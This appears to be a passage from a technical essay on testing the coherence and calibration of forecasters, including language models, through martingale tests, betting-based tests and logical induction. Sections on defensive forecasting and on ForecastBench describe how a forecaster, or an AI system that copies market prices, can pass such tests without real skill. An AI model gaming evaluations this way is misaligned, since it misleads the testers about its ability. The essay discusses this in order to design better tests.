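The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived another test from the martingale property. It compares how much a series of probabilities moves with how much uncertainty falls over the series. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. Uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

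In the barometer example, a system that conditions starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 or 0.2. Its movement is 0.3², or 0.09, and its uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. More generally, if p is today's price, q is tomorrow's, and the average of q is p, then the expected movement and the expected reduction in uncertainty both equal the average of q² minus p².

The two quantities need not match in any single series. All three series below start at 0.5 and end at 0.8.

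| Prices | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.06 |

The second forecaster changed her mind a lot relative to the certainty she gained, and the third became fairly confident with little movement. Either could happen by luck, so a tester calculates the excess for many series and checks whether the average differs significantly from zero, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes. That paper also recommends checking whether the excess varies with the strength of the evidence. Overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence can cancel in an overall average.

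The test is more closely related to the Martingale Score than it looks. For a move from p to q, the excess is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p).

This is positive when the price moves from its starting point in the direction of 0.5 and negative when it moves in the opposite direction. Excess movement and the slope therefore usually have opposite signs.

Excess movement misses some predictable changes, because the formula gives zero for any step that starts at exactly 0.5, wherever the price moves. The underreacting system in the barometer example could predict that its price for rain would fall from 0.5 to an average of 0.4, and a bettor could guarantee a profit from this, yet its expected excess movement is zero. A tester should therefore also check the average change in price.

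Miscalibration affects this test as it affects the regression. On mornings when her forecast is 0.6, the underconfident rain forecaster raises it by an average of 0.04, so her average excess is (1 − 1.2) × 0.04 = −0.008. With enough mornings, she would fail the test even though she is coherent.

### Agents choosing experiments

Akke and colleagues applied both tests to models that had to find the best candidate in a large set, such as the combination of ligand, base, solvent, concentration and temperature that works best for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a few experiments and saw the results, which came from published data. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The study used seven datasets, six of them for the analysis of beliefs.

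A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read each model's reasoning and estimated the probability that each option, such as a particular ligand, belonged to the best candidate. The researchers also inferred each model's beliefs from how often it selected each option. The two measures had a correlation of 0.76 across 1,350 runs, so the judge's estimates agreed reasonably well with the models' choices.

Noise inflates movement as well as lowering the slope. Each measured change contains two reading errors, which add 2σ² to the average squared change. The researchers estimated this amount by multiplying successive changes together. An error that makes one reading too high raises the change before it and lowers the change after it, so for a rational agent the average product is −σ². Multiplying that average by −2 gives the amount to subtract. The method is conservative because an agent that really overreacts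 and then reverses itself also produces negative products, so the correction removes some of that overreaction along with the noise.

They checked both corrections on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent, with artificial noise added to its beliefs.

| Measure | Rational agent should score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0 | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Excess movement | 0 | 0.024 | −0.001 |

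Without the corrections, the tests would have classified a rational agent as overreacting. After correction, neither score differed significantly from zero. But the corrections assume that errors in different rounds are independent, so some of the bias would remain if the judge partly repeated its mistakes from one round to the next.

Even after correction, the language models had negative slopes and positive excess movement at every step. Their beliefs moved about three times as far at the first update as at later ones. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the chemical names with generic labels and when they disguised the task entirely, using options such as "birch" and "Lamborghini", so mistaken chemical knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

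Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to data, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. The noise correction doesn't explain the disagreement, since it would raise He and colleagues' slopes, which were already positive. A more likely reason is that Akke and colleagues' models received new results in every round, while He and colleagues' models mostly had only their own reasoning to respond to. The two studies also used different models and asked about different kinds of belief.

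An agent can overreact in this sense and still be coherent. It might wrongly believe that one good result reveals a great deal about a ligand, and condition perfectly on that assumption. Its confidence would rise too far and later fall back, so it would fail both tests even though no one could make a Dutch book against it. The mistake would still matter to a laboratory deciding whether to let a model spend its budget.

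### Using the model's own expectations

A tester can avoid the confusion with calibration by averaging the possible later prices using the system's own probabilities. In the radar example, she could ask the system in the morning how likely the image is to be favourable. The underconfident system would say 50%, and its possible noon prices of 0.8 and 0.4 would average 0.6, as they should.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran a similar test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, but let models generate their own evidence. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 results from a biased coin and had it continue the sequence many times. If the order of the tosses doesn't matter, the average prediction should stay the same as the model adds invented results, because these contain no new information about the coin. They compared each model's results with the range expected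 from a Bayesian model.

Over 25 invented tosses, most models stayed within that range, although GPT-4 often didn't. Over 100 tosses, more of them fell outside it. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test with invented patients described in words. The other models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two sizes of GPT-3, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Falck and colleagues also warn that small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each toss has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 tosses.

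Failing this test doesn't expose a model to a Dutch book either. A model might give the next toss a 50% chance of heads and the hundredth a 60% chance. These probabilities are for different events, and they would be coherent if the coin were changing. They conflict only with the assumption that every toss has the same unknown bias. For the hundredth toss alone, a model that generates one toss at a time satisfies the martingale property automatically, because its current probability for that toss is the average of the probabilities it would give just before the toss.

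Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided this difficulty by having models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. They read the probability of each option directly from the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when the list of answers started with five the model had given separately, and when the model was fine-tuned to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

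The early drift may partly reflect how a model writes a list of answers rather than how it estimates which answer is right. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but 50% when the researchers used the repeated answers. Adding the five separate answers restored its accuracy to 78%.

Models whose beliefs drifted less were not reliably better calibrated. On the same questions, the five added answers raised the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy from 0.13 to 0.20. When the model was also fine-tuned, the gap fell to 0.07, compared with 0.11 for direct questions. But on school science questions, the fine-tuned model with one added answer had a gap of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for the original model asked directly. Kim and colleagues accept that a model can have stable beliefs and still be badly calibrated.

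## The bettor's winnings as evidence against a forecaster

A system can have coherent prices and stable beliefs and still be wrong about how often things happen. A bettor cannot be certain of making money from such a system but may still win a lot of it, and those winnings are evidence against the system's prices. The statisticians Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk developed this idea into a general way of checking forecasts, called *testing by betting*.

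### Starting with a dollar

The bettor starts with $1. In each round the system quotes a price p for an event, the bettor chooses a stake, and the gain or loss changes the bettor's capital. The bettor must choose before anyone knows the outcome, and may never risk taking its capital below zero. Without that rule, it could keep borrowing to win back its losses with larger bets. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) points out that neither side needs a plan. The system can forecast rain one day and temperature the next.

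Suppose a system always says 0.8, and the bettor bets as if the true probability were 0.6. For every dollar the bettor has, it sells the system 1.25 tickets at 80 cents each, which brings in another $1. It owes the system $1.25 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so each starting dollar becomes 75 cents after a yes and $2 after a no. This is also the Kelly bet for someone who believes the probability is 0.6.

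When the system gives an event probability p, a bettor who bets as if the probability were q multiplies its capital by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. Each factor is the probability the bettor gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the system gave it.

| Outcomes | Bettor's capital |
|---|---|
| 16 yes, 4 no (as the system's price implies) | 0.75¹⁶ × 2⁴ = 0.16 |
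| 14 yes, 6 no | 0.75¹⁴ × 2⁶ = 1.1 |
| 12 yes, 8 no | 0.75¹² × 2⁸ = 8.1 |
| 24 yes, 16 no | 0.75²⁴ × 2¹⁶ = 66 |

### Why the test can be read at any time

If 0.8 is the right price, the bettor's average capital after one round is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, which is what it started with. No betting strategy does better on average when the prices are correct, so the chance of the bettor's capital ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939.

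*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) sketches a proof in which the bettor stops as soon as it has at least $20. Its average capital is still $1 after any number of rounds. If the chance that it had reached $20 by then were more than 1 in 20, those cases alone would push the average above $1, and the other cases couldn't offset them because the capital is never negative. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, since a gambler who starts with one coin has little chance of winning everything the casino owns.

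The tester can check the bettor's capital as often as she likes, because the bound covers the chance of ever reaching a given amount. In an ordinary significance test, checking after every outcome and stopping when the result looks bad enough would reject good forecasters far too often. She can even use the highest capital the bettor has reached, as *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains. If a bettor turns $1 into $20 and then loses most of it, reaching $20 still had at most a 1 in 20 chance at correct prices. The bettor could still have been lucky. *The Language of Betting* suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

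Small errors take a long time to find. If q is the real probability and the bettor knows it, the logarithm of its capital grows in each round by an average of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With this growth, a bettor facing a price of 0.8 would reach $20 in about 29 rounds if the real probability is 0.6, 106 if it is 0.7 and 406 if it is 0.75.

The bettor usually doesn't know which way the system is wrong, so it can split its dollar between strategies. If it bets 50 cents as if the true probability were 0.6 and 50 cents as if it were 0.9, it has about $33 after 24 yes outcomes and 16 no outcomes, half of what it would have had by betting the whole dollar on the better strategy. But if a tester gives 20 separate bettors $1 each and one of them reaches $20, she must also count the $19 she gave the others. If they lost everything, she has made no profit on the $20 she put in.

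The bettor can also use information that the system ignores. Suppose the system's 0.8 is right on average over the year, but the true probability is 0.9 in winter and 0.7 in summer. A bettor who looks only at the price will find nothing wrong, while one who knows the season can expect to reach $20 after about 90 events. *Bet on Features* (2026) constructs a bettor like this for forecasts of quantiles, such as the level that rainfall will stay below nine times in ten.

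### Questions that resolve together

Multiplying the winnings is valid only if the system takes account of the outcomes already known when it sets each price, but testers of language models often collect all the prices before revealing any outcomes. Suppose five questions all depend on the same election, so that all five events happen or none does, and the system correctly prices each at 0.8. The bettor in the example doubles its money five times if none happens, so it has a 1 in 5 chance of reaching $32 even though the system has made no mistake.

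The bettor could instead divide its dollar equally among the five questions. Its average capital then stays at $1 however the events are related, but it can at most double its money. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which forecasters issue new forecasts before the old ones have resolved. One of its remedies keeps the test valid but severely slows capital growth, which makes bad forecasts harder to detect.

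*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that when one hidden factor affects many questions in a forecasting contest, a forecaster can improve its chance of coming first by betting on that factor with reckless confidence. The paper says it is unclear whether current language models bet this way, and recommends testing over several separate periods.

### Bad prices and contradictory prices

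A system that prices rain at 0.8 and a dry day at 0.2 is coherent, even though the bettor won $66 from it. The winnings are statistical evidence that the prices fit the outcomes badly, while a Dutch book would prove that the prices contradict one another.

A system's prices can match how often events happen and still let a bettor profit by comparing them. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example in which a system prices an event at 0 or 1, always correctly, and prices its negation at 0.5 every time. The event happens half the time, so both sets of prices match the frequencies, and a bettor who looks at one price at a time can't expect to win. But the two prices always add up to 0.5 or 1.5, so a bettor who looks at both can guarantee a profit of 25 cents per dollar of total stake.

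Contradictions that don't cancel out in this way can prove miscalibration before anyone knows an outcome. If a system always prices an event and its negation at 0.6 each, the prices add up to 1.2. The real frequencies add up to 1, so the prices must differ from them by at least 0.1 on average. Kato generalises this with a bettor whose stake on each question depends only on that question's price. The bettor assumes its worst possible outcome for each group of related questions, and its average profit under that assumption is a lower limit on the average calibration error.

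Kato tried this with two data sets on four AI classifiers, including a commercial model described in its documentation as calibrated. Seven of the eight combinations passed a pilot stage. The test showed a calibration error above zero for all seven, with lower limits from 0.029 to 0.194. A lower limit of zero would not have shown that a classifier was well calibrated, since coherent prices can be badly calibrated.

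### Forecasters who know the bettor's strategy

A forecaster can pass a betting test without knowing anything about the subject if she knows how the bettor will bet. A bettor that acts as if the true probability were 0.6 buys at prices below 0.6 and sells at prices above it. If the forecaster quotes 0.6, the bettor has no reason to bet.

The earliest results of this kind were about calibration. The statistician Philip Dawid showed that no fixed forecasting method is calibrated on every sequence, using the example of weather that responds to the forecast. It rains whenever the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, show that a bettor could double its capital every day in such weather.

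A forecaster can protect herself against outcomes that depend on her forecasts by choosing those forecasts partly at random. If she tosses a coin to decide between 0.49 and 0.51, the weather can't depend on how the coin lands. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

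Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this far beyond calibration, to any test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes and is unlikely to reject a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. If nature chose those probabilities first and told the forecaster, she could quote them and would probably pass. A minimax theorem, like the one behind the largest guaranteed profit, then implies that she also has a randomized method that will probably pass without her being told anything. Shmaya later proved a similar result for a very broad class of tests on infinite sequences of outcomes.

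Vovk and Shafer applied the same argument to betting. They went on to find a simpler method that needs no randomness, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe. In each round the bettor announces what its stake would be at every possible price, and the stake must change continuously with the price. The forecaster then chooses as follows:

- If the stake is zero at some price, she quotes that price and the bettor wins nothing.
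- If the bettor would buy at every price, she quotes 1, and a ticket that costs $1 can't make a profit.
- If the bettor would sell at every price, she quotes 0, and it collects nothing for its tickets.

Because the stake varies continuously with the price, it can't change from buying to selling without passing through zero. So either the bettor stakes nothing at some price, or he buys at every price, or he sells at every price. The forecaster can choose the zero-stake price in the first case, 1 in the second and 0 in the third, and the bettor's capital then never rises, whatever the outcome. Against Dawid's weather, the forecasts settle towards 0.5, where a small change in price hardly affects the stake.

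The resulting forecasts can be useless. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a forecaster who only needs her average forecast to match the frequency of rain. She can forecast 0 on the first day, then 1 if it rained the day before and 0 if it didn't. After 100 days, her average is within 0.01 of the real frequency. But if it rains every other day, starting with the first, she is completely wrong every day, and her Brier score is 1.

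Passing a stricter test requires better forecasts. In one version, Vovk and colleagues had a program choose each price based on its past errors at similar prices. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, its forecasts were almost the same as those of a standard rule based on the frequency so far. Perdomo and Recht regard this kind of correction as a legitimate way to forecast, and it is if the only goal is good scores. But a tester would be wrong to take a pass as evidence that the forecaster understands the weather.

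### Restoring the test's force

The obvious remedy is to keep the bettor's strategy secret. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) note that no forecaster can defeat every test of this kind at once. But they also prove that if the test is picked at random and the forecaster knows the odds of each one, she can still find a random method that will probably pass. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that she could even pass every calibration test that a computer can run, although no computer could carry out her method.

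Olszewski and Sandroni propose asking the forecaster for her whole theory in advance, including what she would say after every possible sequence of outcomes. In the test they construct, a forecaster who knows nothing risks failing on at least one sequence, even if she randomises, but they do not claim that she would probably fail. For 20 yes-or-no events, the theory would contain over a million prices. That is too many to ask of a person, but a tester can get some of them from a language model by showing copies of it different invented histories.

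Another option is to limit what the truth could be. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) restores some of the test's effectiveness by assuming that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability and allowing only forecasts that fit this assumption.

For AI systems, the simplest protection may be to collect all the prices before revealing any outcomes, because a defensive forecaster has to see her past errors to correct them. Doing so doesn't help with questions that depend on one another, such as the five about the election, because an honest forecaster could also do badly on all of them at once, so the tester has to choose questions that she has good reason to think are unrelated. A language model that answers in separate contexts, with no record of earlier results, has little opportunity for defensive forecasting, and much less than an agent that keeps a log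 of its resolved forecasts.

### AI forecasters and the market price

In some recent work, the bets are against claims about an AI model's accuracy rather than the probabilities it states. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such bets to estimate how often a model answers correctly, and *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) uses them to check whether a model's error rate is low enough.

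When a forecaster states probabilities, a prediction market is a natural source for the bettor's own. If the bettor starts with a capital of 1, the logarithm of the bettor's capital is the sum of ln(q/p) over the events that happened and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) over those that didn't, where p is the forecaster's probability and q is the bettor's. If q is the market's price, the bettor therefore makes money exactly when the market has a better total logarithmic score than the forecaster.

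ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a similar comparison using Brier scores. In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 of its forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems. On questions taken from forecasting sites and markets, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters because it uses the market's price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price available in the prompts was ten days older.

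A system that sees the market's price can also copy it to protect itself from this bettor. On the benchmark's index, where answering 50% to everything scores 50, copying the older price would score about 71. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 when the prompt included that price and 51.5 when it didn't, so most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the price. A tester who wants to measure what a model adds should withhold the price and stop the model from finding it on the web.

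## Bettors and systems with limited computing power

The bettors described so far have needed only simple logic, such as the fact that exactly one of two parties will win. A bettor who could use every logical fact would find a Dutch book against almost any system. Suppose a tester asks about the 87,653rd decimal digit of π, and the system gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. This seems sensible for a system that hasn't calculated the digit. But only one answer is mathematically possible, and a bettor who has calculated it can pay 10 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar.

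This kind of uncertainty, about claims that logic or calculation has settled but the system hasn't yet worked out, is called *logical uncertainty*. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it. If the digit is 7, that is a truth of arithmetic just as 1 + 1 = 2 is, so the rules of probability require a system to be equally sure of both.

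How much computation coherence requires depends on which truths must have a price of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three versions of the rule, covering the truths of propositional logic (which deals only with words like "and", "or" and "not"), all logical truths, or all necessary truths. A program can check a propositional truth by trying every combination of true and false, although the number of combinations doubles with each additional basic claim. For the richer logic that mathematicians use, no program can price every logical truth at 1 and every contradiction at 0, so no computer can be fully coherent under the two stronger versions.

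### A bettor who knows no more logic than the system

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). He started from the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Hacking answered that people have to respect a logical fact only once they know it. A Dutch book then counts against a person only if constructing it requires no logical knowledge beyond what she already has.

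In the linear program described earlier, this changes only the list of possible outcomes. A system that knows nothing about the digit of π faces ten outcomes, and its ten prices of 0.1 are coherent. If it then works out that the digit is odd, five outcomes remain. If it doesn't change its prices, the bettor can buy the five odd tickets for 50 cents, sell it the five even ones for 50 cents and collect a dollar, a guaranteed profit of 0.1 per unit of total stake.

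The proposal excuses too much ignorance. A system that recognised no logical relations would be coherent whatever prices it quoted, and one that could have checked an important fact in a second would not be penalised for failing to do so. The tester also has to decide what counts as knowledge in a language model. She could ask the model whether one claim implies another, and let the bettor use only the relations it confirms. A model that confirms a relation in one context and violates it in another would then fail by Hacking's standard too.

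### Bets that may never pay

Even a bettor with no more logic than the system may be unable to collect its winnings. The usual argument for additivity assumes that every bet is eventually settled, but mathematicians might never prove or refute a conjecture such as Goldbach's, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A ticket on "Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false" can pay at once, because the statement is a truth of ordinary logic, but separate tickets on the conjecture being true and on its being false may never pay.

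Suppose the system prices the either-or statement at 1, and a ticket pays only when someone proves the claim on it.

| Prices of the conjecture and its negation | Bettor's trades | Profit if someone settles it | Profit if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | Sells both, buys the either-or ticket | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | Buys both, sells the either-or ticket | $0.20 | −$0.80 |

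The bettor is guaranteed a profit only when prices are too high, so for two claims that cannot both be true, the argument shows only that their prices must not add up to more than the price of "one or the other". This weaker rule is called *sub-additivity*. It allows the system to price the conjecture and its negation at 0.4 each, which is reasonable if the tickets pay only on proof and there is a 20% chance that neither will ever be proved. Ordinary additive probabilities could still be right, but this bettor has no guaranteed way to profit from a system whose prices add up to less than they require.

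### Bettors limited to a few claims

A system's prices can also be incoherent without anyone having time to detect it. Dragonevskiy cites a result from the late 1980s and early 1990s that checking whether a list of prices is fully coherent is *NP-complete*. If the prices are coherent, a short list of outcomes and their probabilities proves it, and a computer can check that proof quickly. But nobody knows a method that always finds such a proof quickly, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. A hundred unrelated yes-or-no claims have about 10³⁰ possible outcomes, and the linear program needs a constraint for each.

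Limiting the bettor to a few claims at a time makes the task manageable. A hundred claims contain 161,700 sets of three, and each set has at most eight combinations of true and false. For any fixed limit k, the work of checking every set of up to k claims grows only as a power of the number of claims. But the tester has to know which combinations are possible. This is obvious for simple patterns, such as a claim and its negation, but can be hard to work out for complicated claims.

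Such a bettor misses any contradiction that takes more claims to expose than its limit allows. In the three-candidate election described earlier, any two of the 0.8 prices were coherent together, so a bettor limited to two claims would have missed the Dutch book that used all three.

The same thing can happen at any limit. Suppose ten people of different heights stand in a circle, and for each person, a system sets a price of $0.92 on a ticket that pays $1 if that person is taller than the next. Any nine of these claims can be true or false in any combination, so a bettor limited to nine can't guarantee a profit. But all ten can't be true together, so a bettor who can use all ten sells the system the tickets for $9.20 and pays out at most $9.

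Dragonevskiy expected that a model trained against a limited bettor would become coherent only on patterns within the bettor's limit. In the experiments described earlier, however, a model trained on pairs of claims also improved on chains of three, so the bettor's limit may not strictly limit what the model learns.

### An adversary who chooses the proofs

A system that keeps calculating has to change its betting prices as it learns more logical facts. One approach is to treat the results of its own calculations as evidence. Suppose it gives a conjecture a 50% chance of being true and a day's search a 20% chance of finding a proof. If the search fails, its price for a bet on the conjecture should fall to 0.375, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. This approach requires probabilities for the results of the system's searches as well as for mathematical claims.

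A simpler system conditions on each claim when someone proves it. Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of rational agency, showed that an adversary can keep such a system's beliefs swinging forever by choosing which proofs to reveal, even though all the proofs are valid.

Let A be a claim that the axioms neither prove nor refute, with a current price of 0.5. To lower the price, the adversary finds a claim B that follows from A but that the system considers at most 50% likely given A. The adversary then reveals the proof that A implies B. The system rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which held at least half of A's probability. If it held exactly half, A's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and its price falls to a third. Seven such proofs bring the price below 0.01. The adversary can raise it again by doing the same with the negation of A.

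The adversary can't run out of suitable proofs. If the system gave more than 50% to everything that follows from A, a program could use the system's prices to separate the claims A proves from those it refutes, and logicians have shown that no program can do this for a theory that includes arithmetic. This argument assumes that the system's probabilities are computable, that the prices of a claim and its negation add up to 1, and that the system never becomes completely certain about A.

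The adversary could buy a ticket on A at 1 cent, raise the price to 99 cents and sell the ticket back, as often as it liked. The system's mistake is to condition on the fact that A implies B while ignoring that somebody chose to reveal it.

Sam Eisenstat designed a system that resists this. It assumes that the sentences it sees are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, skipping any that contradict earlier ones. Suppose A has a one in a thousand chance of being drawn. However many proofs the adversary has revealed, if none contradicts A, the next sentence has at least that chance of being A, so the price of A can't fall below 0.001. The same argument for A's negation keeps the price from rising too close to 1. This bound doesn't by itself rule out smaller swings.

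### A market open to every efficient strategy

Garrabrant and colleagues' theory, called *logical induction*, limits the bettors' computing power instead. In the theory, a market sets a price each day for every sentence in a mathematical language, while a slow process publishes proofs. By day n, for example, it might have published every proof of at most n characters.

The bettors are computer programs, which Garrabrant and colleagues call *traders*. On day n, a trader must produce its strategy in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy sets how many tickets the trader will buy or sell on each sentence, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. These amounts must change continuously with the prices, as in the defensive forecasting method in the previous section.

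A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains over time are unlimited but its possible losses are not. The possible values of its tickets depend on which ways of making sentences true or false haven't yet been ruled out by the published proofs and propositional logic. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 11, the trader has risked only $5 before then. Every ticket is then certain to be worth $1, so after 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing without limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader of this kind can exploit it. A trader may still make a guaranteed profit from a logical inductor, as long as the total is finite.

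This way of counting winnings also deals with bets that never pay. Suppose someone has proved that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither has a proof of its own. A trader who buys ten tickets on one at 20 cents and ten on the other at 30 cents has spent $5 on tickets worth at least $10 in every remaining case. Under the theory, the $5 difference is a gain even if nobody ever pays the trader. The theory recovers additivity by changing what counts as winning, so it won't persuade someone who thinks only money a bettor can collect should count.

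Garrabrant and colleagues show that a program can set prices that satisfy this criterion:

1. The program lists every possible trader. It can do this by pairing each computer program with each possible time limit and stopping any that run over.
2. It gives copies of each trader budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and reduces their trades so that no copy can lose more than its budget.
3. It combines the copies into one large trader, multiplying the trades of the kth trader with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can lose at most $2, because the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. The kth trader joins on day k, so the program has only finitely many to deal with each day.
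4. It looks at the combined trader's strategy before setting the day's prices. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

Such prices always exist. Consider a rule that raises the price of each sentence the trader buys and lowers the price of each one it sells, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only tickets that cost a dollar and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't profit. The program approximates these prices closely enough to keep the trader's gain on day n to at most 2^(−n) dollars, which adds up to less than $1 over all days. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would also make unlimited gains, so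 no single trader can.

Unlike a defensive forecaster facing one simple bettor, the market has to guard against every efficient strategy at once, which is much harder to do without learning something. Garrabrant and colleagues' shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains that if the prices didn't reflect a pattern that an efficient program can find, some trader would use the pattern to exploit the market.

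### What follows in the limit

The price of each sentence eventually settles. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 for ever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. The price settles under any computable way of publishing proofs, including one that chooses them by looking at past prices, so Demski's adversary can't make a logical inductor's beliefs swing for ever.

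The final prices are coherent. Every theorem has a price of 1 and every refutable sentence has a price of 0, and sentences that the axioms don't settle have probabilities that agree with one another.

More usefully, the market's prices can reflect a pattern before its individual cases are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input would prove the claim for that input, but might take millions of days. The market's day-n price for the claim about input n still approaches 1 as n grows. If the price stayed below 0.9, a trader could repeatedly buy a ticket, wait for the program to finish and make at least 10 cents. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the market's prices settle at about 10% for each possible digit.

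Logical inductors also come to approximately satisfy the martingale property. For any sequence of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, the market's price for the nth sentence on day n gets closer, as n grows, to the market's expectation that day of the sentence's later price.

The theory also covers sentences about the market's own prices. Consider a sentence that is true if its price that day is below 50 cents and false otherwise. Below 50 cents everyone would want to buy it, and at 50 cents or more everyone would want to sell, which is the same problem as in Dawid's weather example. In a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents and eventually comes so close that no trader can tell which side it is on.

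Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that writers on logical uncertainty have wanted a reasoner to have. They designed their program to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. This result is the best argument for taking resistance to exploitation by limited bettors seriously as a standard of rationality.

### What does not follow by any given day

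The criterion doesn't limit a logical inductor's prices in its first million days. One could replace them all with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a finite amount over a finite period. Observing a system for any finite time therefore can't show whether it meets the criterion.

The prices that Garrabrant and colleagues' program produces are also badly incoherent every day. The program gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences, so there is always a sentence priced at 0 whose negation is also priced at 0. A bettor who saw all the prices could buy a ticket on each and be certain of a dollar. That is a guaranteed profit of 0.5 per unit of total stake, the worst possible result for an event and its negation. The traders can't do this because they must name the sentences they might trade before the program sets its prices, while the bettor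 in an ordinary test chooses afterwards.

The theory also does not give a useful estimate of how long the prices take to become sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their program converges slowly, uses its resources inefficiently and is impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, adds that the theory neither sets an upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do nor estimates how much computation particular tasks will need.

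These limitations are worse for a language model that answers questions in separate contexts. Its parameters don't change between answers, and it keeps no record of the bets it has lost, so it may repeat the same contradiction indefinitely. This is still a fault, even though another kind of system would eventually correct it. The check on small sets of claims is much more informative for such a model.

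### Learning which choices pay

Logical induction sets prices but doesn't choose between actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the idea to a system that faces a series of decisions. In each round the system chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward.

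The theory requires that the system's estimates not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the system estimates, the system must also have tested the hypothesis's recommendations and found that the rewards fell short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round a system can take either a known sum or a ticket that pays $1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly that amount. That promise always holds, so the system's estimate must eventually be at least as high. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises slightly less than 50 cents. If the system can't predict the digits, tests will show that the ticket pays at least that much on average. The system's estimate must therefore approach or exceed the larger of the known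 sum and 50 cents, and the system must actually earn that much on average. It can do this only by taking the ticket in nearly all rounds when the known sum is below 50 cents and the known sum in nearly all rounds when it is above.

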